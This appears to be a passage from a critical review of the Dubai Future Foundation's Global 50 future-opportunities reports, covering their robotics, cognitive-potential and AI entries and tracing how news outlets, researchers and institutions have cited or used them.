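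This is speculative, and the foundation mostly says "may". It is less cautious when it says that AI "will significantly transform workflows" and deliver gains in accuracy and productivity. The source for that claim is another Thomson Reuters page, whose full title includes the phrase "discover the revolutionary impact of AI".

### What makes a robot responsible?

"The Responsible Robot", first published in 2024, examines what would happen if sustainable development were central to robotics. The foundation says robots could help the world reach up to 46% of the targets in the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which cover matters such as hunger, health and infrastructure.

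At present, robots mostly do other things. Car manufacturers install 6.11 new robots a year for every 1,000 workers, compared with 0.24 across the whole economy, according to a study that the foundation cites. The pathway in the 2026 edition would change this in four stages:

1. Universities, funders and standards bodies redirect research towards development.
2. Researchers test robots in farming, healthcare and disaster relief, and work with local communities to check that the machines are safe, affordable and adaptable.
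3. Successful projects spread to other regions, with the necessary skills and supply chains.
4. Robots become a core part of development infrastructure worldwide.

The main risk the foundation identifies is that robots will remain too expensive for the countries that need them most. Its own evidence suggests this is likely. Large farms recover the cost within two to five years, but small farms take longer, and farms in poor countries are usually small. The foundation lists "innovative financing models" as an enabler, but this mostly restates the problem.

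In this entry, "responsible" refers to what people use robots for, and there is little about how the robots themselves behave. The entry describes safety as something to check during field tests, and its risks and challenges include neither injuries caused by robots nor the question of who would be liable for them.

### Human thought as a national asset

"National cognitive potential", the only new idea in the 2026 report, is the foundation's main response to the worry that AI will make people think less. It would measure how well a country's people can focus, reason and solve problems together. No such measure exists yet. The foundation imagines researchers designing one, cities or countries testing whether it predicts growth, and international institutions and financial markets eventually using it alongside economic statistics.

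The foundation begins by arguing that attention spans are shortening, that AI is reshaping emotional connection, and that there are early signs that frequent AI users are worse at critical thinking. It correctly calls this last finding a correlation, because people who find critical thinking difficult may be more inclined to use AI.

The foundation also claims that countries that adopt AI have an advantage today, but that people will be the main source of lasting advantage once every country has caught up. Some countries may never catch up, though. The foundation itself assumes elsewhere that inequalities will continue, and reports that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North use AI, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. Even if every country does catch up, human thinking will be an advantage only if it still adds something to what machines can do by themselves.

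The best evidence in the entry is economic. Over 40 years, annual growth in income per person was about two percentage points higher in countries whose test scores in mathematics, reading and science were one standard deviation higher. The effect is large, but the data come from decades when people did almost all the thinking, so they can't show whether the relationship will hold with AI.

The foundation recognises that the indicator could do harm by leading governments to undervalue care work or to treat AI as a prerequisite for thinking well. The case for protecting people's ability to concentrate doesn't depend on the economics, since a population that can't judge a machine's output would be in trouble even if it were rich.

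### AI in the public interest

Unequal access to AI has been a recurring concern. Business Wire's *In its third annual edition, The Global 50 addresses key opportunities* (2024) lists "Making AI solutions accessible" among the opportunities for 2024. According to Arabian Business, the special edition of December 2025 lists developing public-interest AI frameworks as an opportunity. Public-interest AI generally means AI built and governed for the benefit of society rather than mainly for profit. Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, was among the contributors to the special edition, according to the foundation's *Dubai Future Foundation launches a special edition of The Global 50 Report*.

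The 2026 edition takes a related but more radical position, that "The Good Economy" can succeed only if AI has an open-source, decentralised ownership structure. It doesn't explain how this could happen when private investors, who presumably want a return, put $285.9 billion into American AI in a single year. Open ownership would also make some risks harder to manage, since nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once copies have been widely shared.

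### Master or multiplier?

The foundation's broadest statement about the dangers of AI is its Technology uncertainty, which has been in the reports since 2022. It ranges between two ends that the foundation calls "master" and "multiplier", and different technologies can follow different paths.

In the roundtables for the 2026 edition, participants talked about algorithms that control people and capture their attention. They asked "What if advancements in AI remove human agency?" and whether AI could advance so fast that it came to control every decision, serious or trivial. They also worried that people might learn to use AI and still lose their jobs, and suggested that such people might need a share of the economic gains.

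The AI experts in the groups thought it short-sighted to focus on AI alone. They expected the real change to come from combining AI with sensors and biotechnology, and they expected the multiplier effects to grow over time.

Technology can be master and multiplier at once, which a single line can't show. A company that leaves all its hiring to AI might become more productive while its managers lose the ability to overrule the system, or even to understand it. In that case, moving towards "multiplier" would not protect against "master". The line also leaves out a third possibility, that AI remains under control but only a few people control it.

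In the discussion of values, participants expected AI to help societies converge on shared values in the long run, and were concerned about human agency and authenticity. If an AI system brings people's values closer together, it matters a great deal who chose the values it promotes.

### Alignment, superintelligence and loss of control

The terms "alignment", "superintelligence" and "loss of control" do not appear in the 2026 edition's chapters on assumptions, uncertainties and megatrends, and the glossary has no entries for them. AI safety researchers use "alignment" for the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. "Superintelligence" means AI far more capable than any human, and "loss of control" means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. "The Responsible Robot" does use the word "alignment", but to mean matching robotics with sustainable development.

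The foundation records the participants' question about AI controlling all decisions but doesn't examine how this could happen, how likely it is or how to prevent it. The technical failures it mentions are more ordinary: biased algorithms, invented facts, and "model drift", where a system's behaviour shifts over time as conditions or data change.

These chapters are meant to help governments prepare for the next five decades, which weakens the case for keeping their discussion of risks short, even in a report about opportunities. The edition is unlikely to have left out superintelligence for being too speculative, since it includes an entry on teleporting living things.

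## Who has cited or used the reports?

The Dubai Future Foundation is the most visible user of its Global 50 reports. News outlets cover each edition, mostly by condensing the foundation's press releases. There is little public evidence that independent researchers cite the reports, or that any government or company has started a project because of them.

### News coverage

Articles about the 2026 edition clearly draw on the Dubai Future Foundation's release. Entrepreneur Middle East's *Dubai Future Foundation Highlights 50 Emerging Opportunities Across Key Industries* covers the topics in nearly the same order, with the same figures and quotations from Al Gergawi. Fast Company Middle East's *Dubai Future Foundation unveils 50 future opportunities* is shorter and more freely written. It mainly adds the claim that collaboration will matter as much as technological progress, which goes further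 than anything in the release. Neither article quotes anyone outside the foundation or mentions a weakness in the report.

Both articles also call the opportunities "emerging", although 49 of the 50 had appeared in earlier editions. Entrepreneur Middle East explains that the foundation was reviewing old ideas, but Fast Company Middle East doesn't, so its readers would probably think all 50 were new.

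The Arabic coverage presents the predictions as more certain than the English does. According to Al Bayan's *«دبي للمستقبل» تطلق «تقرير الفرص المستقبلية* (2026), new materials will "soon" make it possible to produce clothes that supply the body's minimum daily vitamins, and people will "soon" be able to receive electricity without loss in transmission. The English release says only that these things "could" happen. Al Bayan also changes the assumption that inequalities will continue into one that the gap between societies will widen.

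The newspaper may not have made these changes itself. Emarat Al Youm's *محمد القرقاوي* (2026), published the same day, has almost the same opening paragraphs as Al Bayan's article, so both papers probably worked from an Arabic release. Both also say more than 180 experts helped analyse the opportunities and how to carry them out, whereas the roundtables were about the uncertainties.

Earlier editions had similar coverage. In 2025, Gulf Today ran a text credited to WAM, the UAE's state news agency, that opens with the same words as the Dubai Media Office's announcement. Khaleej Times' *Dubai* (2022) has a staff reporter's byline, but its first sentence closely follows the press release that Al Bawaba had carried a day earlier. The headline differs, presenting sustainability, health and innovation as "key job trends in 50 years", which makes a collection of ideas sound like a labour-market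 forecast.

Some apparent coverage isn't journalism. The Business Wire release for the 2024 edition appeared on the stock-market pages of the Observer-Reporter, an American local newspaper, but that shows only that the foundation paid for wide distribution. The National's *How to think like a futurist* (2022) is an opinion piece about the first edition that invites readers to download the report from "our website", so the writer was evidently speaking for the foundation.

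This is common, since many organisations publish annual reports and few journalists have time to check a 300-page document on fifty subjects. But the number of articles is mainly evidence of how well the foundation's press office works, and only weak evidence of whether the reports are good.

### Following the figures

The easiest way to see whether anyone checked the report is to follow a few numbers from the 2026 edition to the release and then to the news:

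| Subject | 2026 report | Release | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenised bonds | Over 20 "government-related" bonds in nine currencies | More than 20 government bonds in eight currencies | Entrepreneur Middle East and Fast Company Middle East leave the figure out |
| Electricity in 2035 | 55% from renewables | 55% from clean energy sources | Entrepreneur Middle East and Al Bayan follow the release |
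| Infectious diseases | Over 75% of emerging ones arise where ecosystems and biodiversity have been disrupted | 75% of new ones emerge where the disruption was "severe" | Entrepreneur Middle East and Al Bayan follow the release |

The figures in the report column come from the Dubai Future Foundation's chapters on assumptions and megatrends. The figures of eight and nine currencies may come from different counts. The release covers bonds since 2018, while the report gives no starting year but values the bonds at more than $4 billion. "Government-related" is also broader than "government", since it could include bonds from public agencies or development banks.

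The electricity figure matters more. People usually count nuclear power as clean but not as renewable, so if renewables alone reached 55%, the share of clean energy would be higher. Anyone who compared the release with the report could have noticed the difference, but both outlets that used the figure copied the release's version. The word "severe" makes the finding about diseases narrower than the one in the report, because it excludes mild disruption.

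These minor slips aren't evidence that the report's own figures are wrong, but they show that printing a number in several newspapers doesn't make it more reliable when all of them took it from the same page.

### Researchers and institutions

Scholarly citations are hard to find. Searches for the report's title in PubMed, a medical research database, and arXiv, a collection of scientific preprints, turn up no paper that cites it. This is only weak evidence that scholars haven't cited the report, because such searches mainly cover titles and abstracts rather than reference lists, and neither database specialises in public policy or future studies, where citations would be most likely.

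The foundation has also made citations of the reports a little harder to trace. All five annual editions have the same title, so only the year distinguishes them. The recommended citation in the special edition of December 2025 misspells the subtitle as "Global Solutions and Share Futures", so a search for the correct subtitle could miss works that copied the error.

People from several respected institutions contributed to that special edition, which is different from citing or using it. Arabian Business names Creon Butler, who directs the global economy and finance programme at the British think tank Chatham House; Sara Hooker of Cohere Labs, an AI research group; and Rufus Pollock, founder of the Open Knowledge Foundation, which promotes open data. Their participation suggests that serious people thought the project worth some of their time, but it doesn't mean that they or their employers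 agree with the rest of the report.

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, whose president also contributed, has a web page about the special edition that copies the description on the Dubai Future Foundation's site word for word and adds only the president's name, so it is not the outside recommendation it first appears to be. Contributors can also have commercial interests. One was the chief commercial officer of Space42, a satellite and AI company, and one of the edition's 14 opportunities is to expand satellite internet access.

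The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting in Davos, is a more important partner. It produced its list of ten emerging technologies for 2025 with the foundation, according to Dubai Media Office's *WEF and DFF launch Top 10 Emerging Technologies of 2025 report*. The list is a separate publication from the Global 50, but it shows that a large international organisation is willing to work with the foundation's researchers.

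### From an opportunity to "The Future of Progress"

The idea from the reports that most clearly led to further work is about how to measure national success. Gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services a country produces, has been the main measure of progress for nearly 80 years, but it leaves out a lot. For example, if a country cuts down a forest and sells the timber, GDP goes up, and nothing is subtracted for the lost forest.

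The foundation raised the idea of new definitions of success in the 2023 edition of the Global 50, then developed it in a separate report, *The Future of Progress*. According to the Dubai Media Office's announcement, the researchers looked at 18 countries' approaches to going beyond GDP and 21 global indices. They also consulted experts from the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, UN bodies and several universities. They then described four scenarios and made four recommendations:

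1. Propose a global definition of progress.
2. Set up a global working group to design a preliminary framework for a new measure.
3. Agree on principles of progress.
4. Choose pilot sites around the world to test and refine each part of the measure.

This is far more than the few pages an idea gets in the Global 50, and the researchers left some difficult questions open, such as whether a new measure should still include GDP. But their scenarios assume that technology, including AI, will help the transition, whereas in the Global 50 the foundation treats technology's effect on people's lives as one of its five great uncertainties. AI could plausibly hinder the transition, for instance if governments filled gaps in their data with estimates from a model that nobody could check.

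The fourth recommendation would best test a government's commitment, because a government that agreed to be a pilot site would have to collect new data and publish the results, even if they were unfavourable. The announcement names no pilot site, but the idea has reappeared in further publications. The special edition of December 2025 includes new measures of quality of life, according to Arabian Business, and the 2026 edition suggests that the definition of growth could one day account for harms such as deforestation.

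Even if countries adopt a new measure, it will be hard to tell how much the Global 50 contributed. The foundation acknowledges the many earlier efforts to move beyond GDP, and some of the experts it consulted were already working on them. Its contribution may be to bring these people together, which could be valuable even if there is little evidence of it.

### Forums and an art installation

The foundation also uses the Global 50 to organise its events. Its agenda for the 2024 Dubai Future Forum, its annual conference, has a page headed "The Global 50 Opportunities 2024" (Dubai Future Foundation, 2024). The 2025 forum's themes included "Empowering Societies", "Reimagining Health" and "Optimising Systems", according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Future Foundation announces partners for Dubai Future Forum 2025* (2025). These are the report's categories with the word order reversed. Ideas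 from the events also enter the reports, as national cognitive potential did.

The most unusual use was an installation at Alserkal Art Week, in a Dubai arts district, from 17 to 24 November 2024. According to Dubai Future Foundation's web page, the Global 50 inspired it. The foundation's *Our Future(s)* (2024) says that visitors considered questions about the uncertainties of the future, and that the room's light and sound changed with their collective response. There were also sessions on creative writing and "sound healing". The podcaster Nour Hassan, who visited the installation and interviewed one of the foundation's marketing managers about it, adds that the room smelled like the Museum of the Future.

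The foundation hoped that the responses would help it understand "public sentiment" and shape strategies. The installation was a good way to get people talking, but not to measure what the public thinks. The visitors had chosen to go to an art event, so they may have been wealthier, better educated or more curious about technology than most people in Dubai. They also responded as a group, in a room that showed them how the group felt, which could easily influence what they said next. More visitors wouldn't have solved either problem. A much smaller survey of randomly selected people, answering in private, would be a better guide.

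### Governments and companies

No known law, budget or project names a Global 50 entry as its origin. One that did would be the best evidence of practical influence. The foundation's closest claim to such influence is the Centre for Global Future Opportunities, which it launched with the World Economic Forum in October 2026. According to Emirates 24|7's *Hamdan bin Mohammed witnesses launch of Centre for Global Future Opportunities* (2026), the centre is meant to turn technological, economic and social opportunities into policies and pilot projects.

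That is very close to the aim of the fifth edition, and the centre's name resembles the report's full title. But Al Bayan's *حمدان بن محمد يشهد إطلاق «المركز العالمي لفرص المستقبل»* (2026), a short news item on the launch, does not mention the Global 50. If the centre picks entries from the reports for its pilots, that will be the first direct link between the reports and a project. The centre is too new to have results.

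The foundation's deputy chief executive, Abdulaziz Al Jaziri, discussed the same ambition a few days later in an Al Bayan interview, *دبي تحوّل استشراف المستقبل إلى فرص ومشاريع* (2026). The newspaper asked him how Dubai Future Week, a gathering of more than 10,000 participants planned for November 2026, would turn discussions into projects with measurable effects. He answered that people with ideas would meet investors and officials who could support them, and that he wanted results whose impact could be assessed. Projects could plausibly start this way, but he gave no example of one that already had.

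He also listed the sectors where Dubai most wants investment, including AI, health technology, robotics, clean energy and space. All of them feature in the Global 50, but also in many other governments' plans, so the overlap doesn't show that the reports influenced Dubai's priorities. The foundation could just as well be choosing topics that its government already cares about.

The lack of documented effects doesn't prove that the reports have failed. Officials seldom record where they first came across an idea, and dozens of Dubai government staff belong to the network that took part in the 2026 edition, so the reports may have had influence that can't be traced. Many of the opportunities are also decades away, so nobody is likely to have built them yet.

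### Outside views of Dubai's foresight

Published criticism and independent praise of the Global 50 are equally hard to find. Outsiders have written more about the foundation's conferences and museum, but their comments are only indirectly relevant to the reports.

In *Trip Report Dubai Futures Forum and Museum of the Future*, a futurist from the American research organisation Institute for the Future admires the museum's building and describes worrying, before the visit, that the exhibits would put science-fiction style, or the public's expectations of a museum of the future, ahead of deeper thinking about society. The same concern could apply to an entry like "Telepossible", on teleportation.

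The Middle East Institute's *Reflections Dubai Future Forum 2023* argues that futurists in general should help people work through the tensions between different goals, not hide them behind rose-coloured scenarios. This is good advice for the 2026 Global 50 report, which gives little space to the people who would lose from an opportunity. The institute has ties to the foundation, however. At the same forum, it and 35 other institutions from 17 countries joined the Global Futures Society, a network that the foundation coordinates.

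The Al Habtoor Research Centre was more flattering about the 2025 forum, which it called the largest gathering of futurists. It reported over 2,500 attendees and over 200 speakers, the same numbers Dubai's press office had announced before the event. The office had also said people would come from more than 100 countries, which became "more than 100 international institutions" in the centre's account. The centre probably copied the organisers' figures, much as the newspapers did with the report, though attendance may have matched the plan.
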